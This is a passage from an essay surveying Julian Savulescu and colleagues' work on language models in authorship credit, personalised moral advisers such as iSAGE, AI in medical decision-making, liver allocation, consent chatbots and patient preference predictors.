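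Porsdam Mann and Savulescu (2023) compare the user to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. The apprentice is to blame for the flood, but if the spell had worked, he would have deserved less credit than for doing the chores himself. They note that this asymmetry between blame and credit applies to delegation in general, including delegation to other people, and that language models make delegation much more common. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to produce "achievement gaps" at work. If skilled people spend their time supervising models, they will answer for the errors, but few of the good results will count as their own achievements.

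Porsdam Mann and Savulescu also reported surveys, unpublished at the time, from Britain, the United States, Singapore and China. Respondents assigned similar blame whether or not someone had used a language model, but gave much less credit to those who had. They did not reduce credit when the person had used a personalised LLM, a language model adapted to one person's writings, choices or other records.

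Such surveys show how people assign credit, which may differ from how they should. The finding about personalised models is also puzzling, since generating a page takes about the same small amount of work with any model. Respondents may have counted the years spent writing the training data. That would fit Savulescu's lecture, which treats praise as a judgement on someone's choices and commitments over time.

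### AUTOGEN, cocreation and the ground rules of 2024

In the 2023 AUTOGEN experiment, Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and two colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT, on academic papers by the first three. Savulescu's version used 73 publications, which the team turned into 656 training pairs. Each pair included a prompt with a paper's title and abstract and a request for a particular section. Training this version cost $77.73, and training one on all three men's papers cost $174.53.

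Porsdam Mann and Savulescu judged that the fine-tuned model had picked up their style of argument and wrote more coherent and detailed academic prose than the general model. They had trained it only on their own first-author papers, which they had largely written themselves. But they pointed out that anyone could train a model on someone else's papers, and they listed style theft and impersonation among the risks.

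They call the right way to use such a model "cocreation". The user works like a demanding senior co-author, checking the output for accuracy and fit and refining it over several rounds. The lecture contrasts this with a "Slave Model", in which the human merely passes on or plagiarises the output and so becomes the machine's instrument. AUTOGEN generated that explanation of the term.

Savulescu tried the method on a paper about when moral bioenhancement should be mandatory. The paper argues by analogy with vaccination that the state may require moral bioenhancement if the problem is grave, the intervention is safe and effective, less coercive options would do less good, and the burden on each person is small and proportionate. This is a more guarded version of what he and Persson claimed in 2008. He estimated that it took 15 minutes to write the title, abstract and section headings, two hours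 to generate text with AUTOGEN, and two more to edit it with GPT-4. About half the audience at a bioethics conference thought the result was publishable, and he agreed.

A conference audience is a weaker test than blind review, and the topic suited a model trained on the work of Savulescu, who had defended moral bioenhancement for 15 years. He warned that the method needs an initial idea, that this one was particularly straightforward, and that the draft should be a base for further work. The example also shows how hard it is to assign credit for cocreated work, because the human contribution was 15 minutes of planning, some editing and training data from a whole career. Earp has since lectured on "Authorship Without Writing", a paper with Savulescu and others about whether someone who prompts a model to write a paper could count as its senior author without writing any of it.

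In November 2024, Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu published a second op-ed in The Straits Times, *To succeed as an innovation hub, we need ground rules*. It sets out three conditions for using language models in professional and academic work: a human must check the output and vouch for it, humans must contribute substantially, and users must acknowledge that they used AI. The op-ed distinguishes "outcome goods", such as reliable and useful research, from "process goods", such as fairness and transparency in how people produce it. Language models can greatly increase outcome goods. The op-ed describes a colleague, Sumeeta, who could still reason well after severe Covid-19 but needed an hour's rest after writing a paragraph, and who returned to academic writing with the help of these models. Process goods are more at risk. In one survey, 76 per cent of Singaporean workers who used AI admitted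 passing off its work as their own.

The rule on acknowledgement that Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed in 2024 is weaker than their 2023 rule. In 2023 they wanted authors to submit their prompts and the generated text as an appendix, and did so themselves. In the standard statement they recommended in 2024, authors declare that "any use" of generative AI followed ethical guidelines, that every author contributed substantially, and that they checked the work and take responsibility for it. Authors could sign this without revealing whether they had used AI. The op-ed calls for more detail where other experts need it to reproduce the research or judge its credibility. But the credit–blame asymmetry is a reason for disclosure in every case, since readers cannot judge how much credit authors deserve without knowing what they did.

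### A model that answers as Savulescu

Savulescu also returns to moral advice in the lecture, where he distinguishes three kinds of moral AI. "Soft" moral AI uses a person's own values, "intermediate" moral AI challenges them, and "hard" moral AI has moral consciousness. He lists ChatGPT as both soft and intermediate, while the AMA of 2018 was mainly soft.

Savulescu tested a "personalized moral guru" built from his own papers. He asked the model to imagine being Julian Savulescu and expecting a baby. At 24 weeks, doctors find an abnormality that leaves a 90 per cent chance of normal development and a 10 per cent chance of mild to severe brain abnormalities. The question was whether he should have the baby. Savulescu generated a response with his fine-tuned model and gave it to GPT-4, which was better at following instructions. The resulting answer listed considerations on both sides and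 left the decision to the parents' values and circumstances. When he asked for a yes or no, the answer was a tentative yes.

The slides do not give Savulescu's own verdict, so the example demonstrates the model without testing its accuracy. The reply is as evasive as the ChatGPT answer he had criticised in his op-ed, and some of the caution may have come from GPT-4. It also includes the idea that disability might increase people's capacity for love and acceptance, which is surprising from a model of Savulescu, who defended procreative beneficence. However, that principle concerns a choice among possible children, so it does not settle what to do about an existing pregnancy.

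### iSAGE

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised adviser called iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"). Savulescu is the last of the five authors. iSAGE is hypothetical, and the five said that nobody had yet tested language models at giving this kind of personal moral guidance.

The user would choose the material for fine-tuning. It could include written reflections on ethics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas, speech recordings and records of behaviour. Connecting the model to the user's calendar, email, bank and fitness tracker could keep this information up to date. Because the data are sensitive, the authors suggest running the model on the user's own device or on a secure dedicated system.

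iSAGE would work out the user's values from this record. Its advice might take the form that someone who has made the user's past choices is the kind of person who puts one value above another, and so would probably choose a particular option now. It would also give its level of confidence and the factors behind the conclusion, so that the user could reject the description. The reasoning draws on a view of self-knowledge on which people learn their values partly by observing their own conduct, much as a friend might notice a habit of theirs before they do.

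Giubilini and Savulescu had asked users of the AMA to state their values. Giubilini and colleagues now criticise both that design and Savulescu and Maslen's 2015 design as static. Users could revise the values they had entered, but the system did not keep up as experience changed those values. They cite psychological objections from Liu and colleagues in support. The criticism is slightly unfair to the 2015 design, which did adjust to the user's behaviour. But iSAGE would point out a gap between the user's values and conduct and let the user decide which to change, instead of treating a lapse as a new value.

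Their example is an environmentalist who wants a smaller carbon footprint but is also devoted to family who live far away, and who can afford to fly to see them. The person must decide which value is more central to their sense of who they are. They may not know this before choosing, because choices both reveal values and shape them. iSAGE would add evidence that does not depend on the present choice. If the person's record showed that they had often given up comfort for the climate but had never missed a family occasion, iSAGE could tell them that someone with this history would probably fly.

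A second example follows a user called Alex, who values family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE could detect that she was visiting her parents less often and suggest video calls. It could also point out that career had become a higher priority relative to family over the past year, and leave her to consider whether she wanted that.

Alex's case also shows the method's main weakness, which is that conduct reflects what people can afford and what others demand of them, as well as what they value. Alex may work late because she needs the salary, but a model could wrongly infer from her calendar that she is ambitious. Giubilini and colleagues recognise the related risk that users might attend only to the parts of themselves that a system can measure. They also worry that an environmentalist who learns how far they have fallen short might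 give up on the cause, and that users might become whatever the system predicts.

### Inspiration, authority and co-reasoning

Landes and colleagues want advisers to inspire people instead of acting as authorities. They illustrate the difference with two friends deciding whether to go for a walk. One can tell the other that it is raining, or point to the window so that she can see for herself without having to trust him. This matters in ethics because someone who only follows advice may not understand the reasons for it, and so cannot apply them to a new case.

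They judge the 2015 and 2018 advisers to be authority machines but praise iSAGE because it would prompt reflection on a person's past and aims. One of them, Cristina Voinea, also co-wrote the iSAGE paper. Their praise seems too generous. They argue that people are especially likely to defer to a machine that contains their own values, since most people think their values superior to those of others. iSAGE would contain far more about the user than the AMA did, and it too would recommend particular actions. It would give its reasons, which helps, but a user in a hurry could skip them.

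They also apply Savulescu's own standard, that moral enhancement must strengthen a person's motivation to act well. Self-knowledge may strengthen Alex's motivation, because she already wants to see her parents, but it need not motivate someone who learns that they are selfish and does not mind.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, supports personalised advisers but identifies a difficulty, the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines an adviser that models both the user as they are and the person they want to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. If it advises a lapsed vegetarian to decline a meat dish, the user may reply that they no longer hold that ideal. The adviser may have misunderstood them from the start, their values may have changed, or they may be making excuses. Accepting every such revision would indulge weakness of will, but accepting none would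 hold people to values they have outgrown.

Lang applies this to Giubilini and Savulescu's example of the utilitarian who softens their theory when the AMA recommends giving away half their income. They presented the softening as a possible result of reflective equilibrium, but it could equally be a way to avoid giving the money away. Giubilini and colleagues let users reject iSAGE's description of them and hope users will learn from doing so, but do not explain how the system should tell a change of mind from an excuse.

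Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other. The adviser might ask the utilitarian how they felt when they heard the advice, and whether they had met heavy demands before. A sudden, unexplained change of values would need more justification than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser would have to give reasons for its doubts and could not veto the user's decision. If the conversation settled nothing, the adviser would leave its picture of the user unchanged for now.

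That last rule favours old values over new ones. People sometimes change for the better before they can say why, as Lang recognises in the case of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong. An adviser that waited for good reasons would have kept treating Huck as someone who wanted to obey the law. Co-reasoning does give Lang a reply to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who objects that a personalised model tries to predict what the person must decide. The environmentalist's history may make them likely to fly, but that is not a reason to fly. Lang accepts this but argues that the objection defeats only advisers that dictate the answer.

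### Machine paternalism

In the interview published in 2025, Savulescu accepts that machines will make some decisions themselves when there is no time for a person to think, as in a driverless car or perhaps emergency medicine. People would program in their values beforehand. He compares this to a Ulysses contract, in which someone binds their future self, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. The comparison suits a patient who leaves instructions for an emergency better than it suits a car, because Savulescu and his co-authors argued in 2021 that governments, not owners, should set the rules for cars.

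Savulescu wants AI in a supporting role for decisions that allow time for thought, such as whether to have brain surgery. He told Giannopoulou that he and his colleagues have explored "ethical avatars", which combine a person's writings with the general knowledge of a language model. He imagines talking to an enhanced version of himself, or to models of Aristotle and Jesus. But he thinks people should make their own moral decisions where they can, because they, and not a machine, have to take responsibility for their lives. He uses the term "machine paternalism" for a machine deciding for a person what is best for them, which he thinks would be "deeply dehumanizing".

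This position is compatible with his defence, in the same interview, of the God Machine, which he co-invented. The God Machine overrides people to protect their victims rather than for their own good, as a paternalistic machine would.

It is harder to say when an adviser has begun to replace deliberation. Someone who follows their avatar's recommendation every time keeps the right to decide but has stopped deliberating. Lang cites research on automation bias, the tendency to give machines more authority than they deserve, and suggests that it may extend to what a machine tells people about their own values. People may then accept a false description of themselves and gradually change to fit it.

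## AI in medicine and the allocation of healthcare

In medicine, Savulescu cares more about whether a machine's answer does patients good than about how the machine reaches it. The slogan in his lecture slides is "Ethical Justification, NOT Explanation". He names three values that can justify an outcome, which are justice, which he defines as a fair distribution of benefits and burdens; beneficence, or promoting people's interests or well-being; and autonomy. Many AI systems are "black boxes", whose users cannot see how they arrive at a result, whereas a person can follow the workings of an interpretable system. As in the Petrov case, Savulescu thinks this difference matters only if it affects outcomes, which trials and audits can measure.

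He makes the same argument in *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review he wrote with Giubilini, Robert Vandersluis and Abhishek Mishra for the Singapore Medical Journal. They compare AI with aspirin, which doctors prescribed because it worked, without understanding how. They want trials to test the software together with the people who use it, since the result depends on both. They admit this is harder than testing a drug, because AI changes quickly and clinicians' responses to it are hard to predict.

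### What explanation is for

One argument for explanation is that if doctors cannot understand why a system recommends a treatment, they cannot tell the patient, who then cannot give informed consent. The aspirin comparison answers part of this, since people can consent to a drug if they know its likely benefits and risks. But a system may also rank treatments by a goal the patient does not share. The review's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and did not consider quality of life. Savulescu and his co-authors call this machine paternalism, because the programmers' values replace the patient's. They propose that doctors learn what goal a system is designed to pursue and discuss it with the patient, which is itself a kind of explanation, though of the system's purpose rather than its inner workings.

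People also need reasons to challenge a decision. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) argues that when lives are at stake, people deserve to know why an AI decided against them. To find out whether the system treated them correctly, a patient who loses out on an organ needs to know what information it used about them and how much each item counted. Hearing that the system saves more lives overall is little help with this.

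Explanation also helps people find and correct errors. The review describes software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending, which its designers treated as a measure of need. Black patients used fewer services than white patients even when they had insurance, so the software underestimated how ill they were. As Savulescu would expect, an audit by race could detect the disparity, but correcting it required knowing what the software was predicting.

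Audits can also miss an error altogether, as one of Savulescu's recent papers implies. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), on which Savulescu is the last of six authors, considers whether AI could help settle disputes about when further treatment is pointless. Savulescu and his co-authors warn of self-fulfilling prophecies, in which doctors expect a patient to die and withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. Software trained on these records will predict death for similar patients, and if doctors act on the prediction, an audit will find it accurate. A trial that withdrew life support at random would reveal the mistake, but it would be very hard to defend. The co-authors still conclude that AI could ethically help, given suitable regulation.

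Savulescu's position is more moderate than his slogan. In a 2021 paper, he and six co-authors argued that fertility clinics should select embryos with interpretable AI rather than black boxes. The 2024 review repeats that paper's recommendations, including that regulators require interpretable AI "whenever possible", and extends them to AI in general. The slogan and these recommendations are compatible if interpretability is valuable for predicting when a system will fail but not essential to justifying its use. That position is sensible, and it gives explanation much more weight than the slides do.

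### Trust, responsibility and discrimination

The review argues that, strictly speaking, nobody can trust a machine, because trusting someone means being ready to feel betrayed by them. On this view, talk of trusting AI is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

In the review, responsibility also stays with people. The treating doctor is responsible for harm unless the technology had a fault the doctor could not have foreseen or discovered. Designers are responsible if a system is not safe and effective enough, or if they do not make clear which values it pursues and how reliable it is for particular groups. In a 2026 survey, *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71 per cent of patients said that the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI. But the review makes responsibility depend on control and foresight, and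 a doctor may have little of either when a hospital buys an opaque system and expects staff to use it. If Savulescu is right about the credit–blame asymmetry, such doctors will also get little credit when the system works.

The review contrasts two cases in its discussion of discrimination. Researchers at Cambridge built a breast cancer algorithm from the records of almost a million women and left men out because the disease is rare in men and behaves differently. Google's DermAssist app, which helps people identify skin conditions, was available to people of every skin colour in Europe, but only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train its model, and one of the 4,146 used to check it, came from people with the darkest skin type. Savulescu and his co-authors list four possible responses to such gaps. Developers can collect better data, tell each group how well the system works for them and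 let them choose, exclude the groups it serves badly, or use it anyway if it helps everyone enough. They do not rank these responses because the choice depends on a theory of justice.

The review is less convincing on privacy. It suggests that the level of risk people accept with their shopping and social media data should also be acceptable for medical data, though it allows that medical data may be more sensitive. But people often put up with online tracking because they have no practical alternative, so their putting up with it is weak evidence that they find the risk acceptable.

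The review also calls AI an existential threat, a stronger statement on catastrophic risk than any in Savulescu's 2023 op-ed. Its reasons are that a rogue actor could use AI to develop an extremely lethal biological weapon and that AI itself could become self-aware and more intelligent than people, a scenario the review calls "less plausible but not impossible". It cites *Unfit for the Future* in support of regulation.

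### Who should get the liver?

Transplant units have ranked patients by formula since the early 2000s. The MELD score uses three blood tests to estimate how urgently someone needs a liver. Britain's newer Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor to estimate how much longer the patient would live with a transplant. AI could make such predictions more accurate, but allocating organs also requires deciding which predictions matter most.

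*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to design an AI system that allocates livers. In a top-down system, people choose the factors and their weights, such as 70 per cent for urgency and 30 per cent for predicted survival. A bottom-up system learns from transplant committees' past decisions, which avoids an argument about weights but may preserve the committees' biases. Savulescu was the fourth of the paper's five authors.

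An invented case shows how much the ranking of patients depends on the weights. Three patients need the same liver. Asha will probably die within weeks without it, but is unlikely to live long with it. Ben can wait, and would gain many years. Carla is in between, but an earlier formula underestimated the danger from her type of liver disease, and she has already missed a liver she should have had. Each patient has a score from 0 to 1 for urgency, expected benefit and fairness. The last three columns give their totals under different sets of weights, with the weights listed in that order.

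| Patient | Urgency | Expected benefit | Fairness | 70/30/0 | 30/70/0 | 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Asha gets the liver under the first set of weights, Ben under the second and Carla under the third. Even if every prediction in the table were perfectly accurate, the predictions would not settle which weights to use. This supports Savulescu's view that using AI forces people to state values that committees can leave unspoken. It also shows why a patient might want an explanation, since Carla could not object to the first two sets of weights without knowing that they ignored her earlier bad luck.

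Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed adults in Britain online about the use of AI in medicine, including liver allocation. They recruited 200 people and excluded 28 who failed attention checks, which left 172. Of these, 69.2 per cent found AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84.3 per cent for medicine in general. Most expected AI to be more consistent than people (89 per cent) and less biased (82 per cent). But 73.3 per cent thought it less likely to take account of the nuances of individual cases, and 61.6 per cent thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Worry about dehumanisation was the best predictor of finding AI unacceptable.

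Participants also divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, giving the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. On design, 40.7 per cent preferred a system that learned from past human decisions and 34.9 per cent preferred one with programmed objectives. Most wanted urgency, likely survival, years of life gained, age, and past and future drinking to count, but thought past crime, gender and social disadvantage were irrelevant. Their answers hardly changed when the question concerned a human committee instead of an AI.

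The low rank of interpretability seems to favour Savulescu's standard. However, 87.2 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI, and a committee can't do this sensibly without some idea of why the AI chose as it did. Other research finds more demand for explanation. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a Romanian study, cites a survey of hospital patients in 43 countries who preferred explainable AI under a doctor's supervision. Participants in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a small 2026 study of patient advisers who were almost all white, strongly agreed that all patients should know how AI is used and firmly rejected letting it decide treatment alone.

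Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues write that public support, if larger studies confirm it, would give AI allocation democratic legitimacy, but they do not conclude that hospitals should adopt it. Support also matters because transplants depend on donors. Most respondents (72.7 per cent) disagreed that they would be less likely to donate if AI allocated livers, but 10.5 per cent agreed, and the researchers recognise that a fall in donations of that size would be serious. They asked about AI without offering a human alternative because earlier studies had found that people usually prefer humans, and they admit that this may have produced more favourable answers.

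Public approval does not show that a system predicts survival accurately or that its weights are fair. Participants wanted drinking to count, for example, but this could reflect a reasonable belief about survival or a wish to punish drinkers. Savulescu's method of collective reflective equilibrium would treat these reasons differently, but researchers cannot determine from a survey of quick reactions which one participants had.

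### Chatbots for consent and conversation

In Britain, surgeons commonly have a junior doctor obtain a patient's consent. In his slides, Savulescu proposes giving this task to a chatbot called "Consent GPT", arguing that junior doctors are often rushed and may lack specialist knowledge. A chatbot could answer questions for as long as the patient liked and keep a full transcript, and some patients might find it easier to discuss sexual health with a machine. A version trained on the patient's own records might detect when an answer was out of character. Savulescu presents this as joint work, and in his 2024 review he credits the published paper to Jemima Allen, Brian Earp and Julian Koplin.

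The evidence in the slides consists of informal trials with ChatGPT, on topics such as mastectomy. Savulescu calls these trials strikingly promising. The slides also outline a study comparing a junior doctor with general and personalised chatbots, partly to find out whom patients would blame if the conversation left out a complication that later occurred. A transcript would help show what the patient heard, but would not prove that they understood it.

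In a related study, Savulescu, Hazem Zohny and Dominic Wilkinson tested whether GPT-4 can imitate different kinds of doctor. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best, an informative one supplies facts and leaves the choice to the patient, an interpretive one helps patients clarify their values, and a deliberative one discusses those values and may try to persuade. They had GPT-4 generate dialogues in each style, then counted features typical of that style and had an outside coder check the results. They hope patients could try out the styles before choosing one. A more radical possibility is that chatbots could become the main way of talking to patients about their condition.

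In their example, a woman with a high genetic risk of breast cancer fears that her husband will lose interest in her if she has a double mastectomy. The deliberative doctor asks whether she is giving too much weight to physical attraction. The informative doctor explains screening and reconstructive surgery but also recommends talking to her husband, so the two styles overlap. The dialogues show that GPT-4 can sound like different doctors, but not which style helps real patients decide well. Savulescu himself warns that the deliberative style can turn into paternalism.

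### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia cannot consent to treatment. In many countries, relatives must then make a substituted judgement, choosing as the patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

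The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler had suggested predicting such wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics replied that this does not respect the patient as an individual, because she may not want what most women of 26 want. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, therefore propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Savulescu is the last of the paper's twelve authors, and in his slides he calls the same idea an "ethical avatar".

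To build the P4, developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's medical records, emails, blog posts and questionnaire answers, and perhaps on games designed to reveal which outcomes they would trade for others. The developers could give the most medically relevant material more influence by training on it more often. Relatives could fill gaps by answering questions. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much say they would want their family to have, and how certain they would be.

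Earp and colleagues expect the P4 to predict the preferences of people with unusual views better than population averages do, and to handle situations that no survey covered. They also think it could outperform relatives, who find these decisions distressing and often get them wrong. In 2024 they described relatives as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. A later paper by three of the group cites a review in which relatives were wrong in a third or more of cases. That is a better record, so the P4 would have to be more accurate to beat it.

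#### Accuracy, authenticity and consent

No one can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who can no longer express them. Researchers can instead compare a model's predictions with what people who still have decision-making capacity say they would want in hypothetical cases. Where possible, they can also study patients who are close to losing capacity, and ask those who recover. Language models may sound equally confident whether or not good evidence supports their predictions. Earp and colleagues say developers must address this problem before any clinical use.

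Some critics doubted that social media posts reveal people's real values, since people present themselves favourably online. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), again including Savulescu, reply that people also do this when they plan their future care with a doctor, and that a P4 need not use social media.

They also clarify that the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it out of weakness or fear. Someone with a phobia of needles, for example, might still want the benefits of an intravenous drug. This is humane, but it makes the model harder to test, because a survey answer may reflect the patient's fear instead of their values. It also gives the model's designers some power to decide which of a patient's wishes are authentic, and an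 unconscious patient, unlike a user of iSAGE, cannot reject the model's description of them.

Earp and colleagues would like people to decide in advance whether a P4 may be used for them and what data it may use. They suggest running models on local computers to protect privacy. If a patient has left no instructions, the options include asking relatives for permission, using only public information, going ahead anyway, or not using a P4. The 2024 paper does not choose between these, except to say that hospitals should begin by following existing law and ethical standards.

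The data may also be unfair. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain little about the preferences of marginalised patients, though it predicts that models based on an individual's own data will do much better. Those models need enough data to do so, and people who rarely see a doctor or write online may leave very little.

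#### The first tests

Two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, ran the first test with their colleagues. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' answers better than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

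This is encouraging, but it isn't a test of the P4 as Savulescu and his colleagues designed it. The models predicted the answer to one hypothetical question, and they did not learn from anyone's emails or conversations. If relatives are right about two-thirds of the time, an accuracy of 70.6 per cent is a modest improvement. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested their own prototype.

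Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which language models used long interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The models matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as consistently as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve, but the study's figure is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeated their answers 80 per cent of the time, a model that scored 85 per cent on this measure would be right only 68 per cent of the time.

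In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if a patient's emails and records contain evidence of what they wanted, doctors and relatives should read it themselves, because fine-tuning a model on it loses the date and context and cannot tell a joke from a serious statement. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, based on what people in general tend to say. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the records and show the family the patient's own words, with dates and sources.

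The dilemma leaves out one possibility. A patient may have left hundreds of small clues, none of them decisive, and a model might combine these better than a tired relative could. But Marchegiani's tool would do better in a case that Earp and colleagues use to defend the P4. They imagine the P4 citing an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. The email itself would persuade his family, so for them an explanation is part of the justification. They would need to see the original to know that the model had not invented or misread it.

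#### Children

Savulescu's most recent paper on the subject, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, September 2026), extends the idea to children. It discusses Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant. Hannah is based on a real British girl who later changed her mind, had the operation and said at 18 that she was glad. With a predictor, her doctors might have known that this was likely.

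Wilkinson and colleagues deny that such a prediction could support substituted judgement in the adult sense. A P4 for an adult would infer values the patient once held, but one for a child would have to predict future values, which may depend on the decision itself. Being allowed to refuse may have let Hannah reconsider, and forced surgery might have left her opposed to it. The evidence is also lopsided, because only children who survive can later say whether they approve. The three authors would use predictions mainly for children who cannot yet fully decide for themselves but later will, as one consideration in judging their best interests. If a young person already has an adult's capacity to decide and the law gives them an adult's "right to be wrong", even a certain prediction of regret would not justify overruling them.
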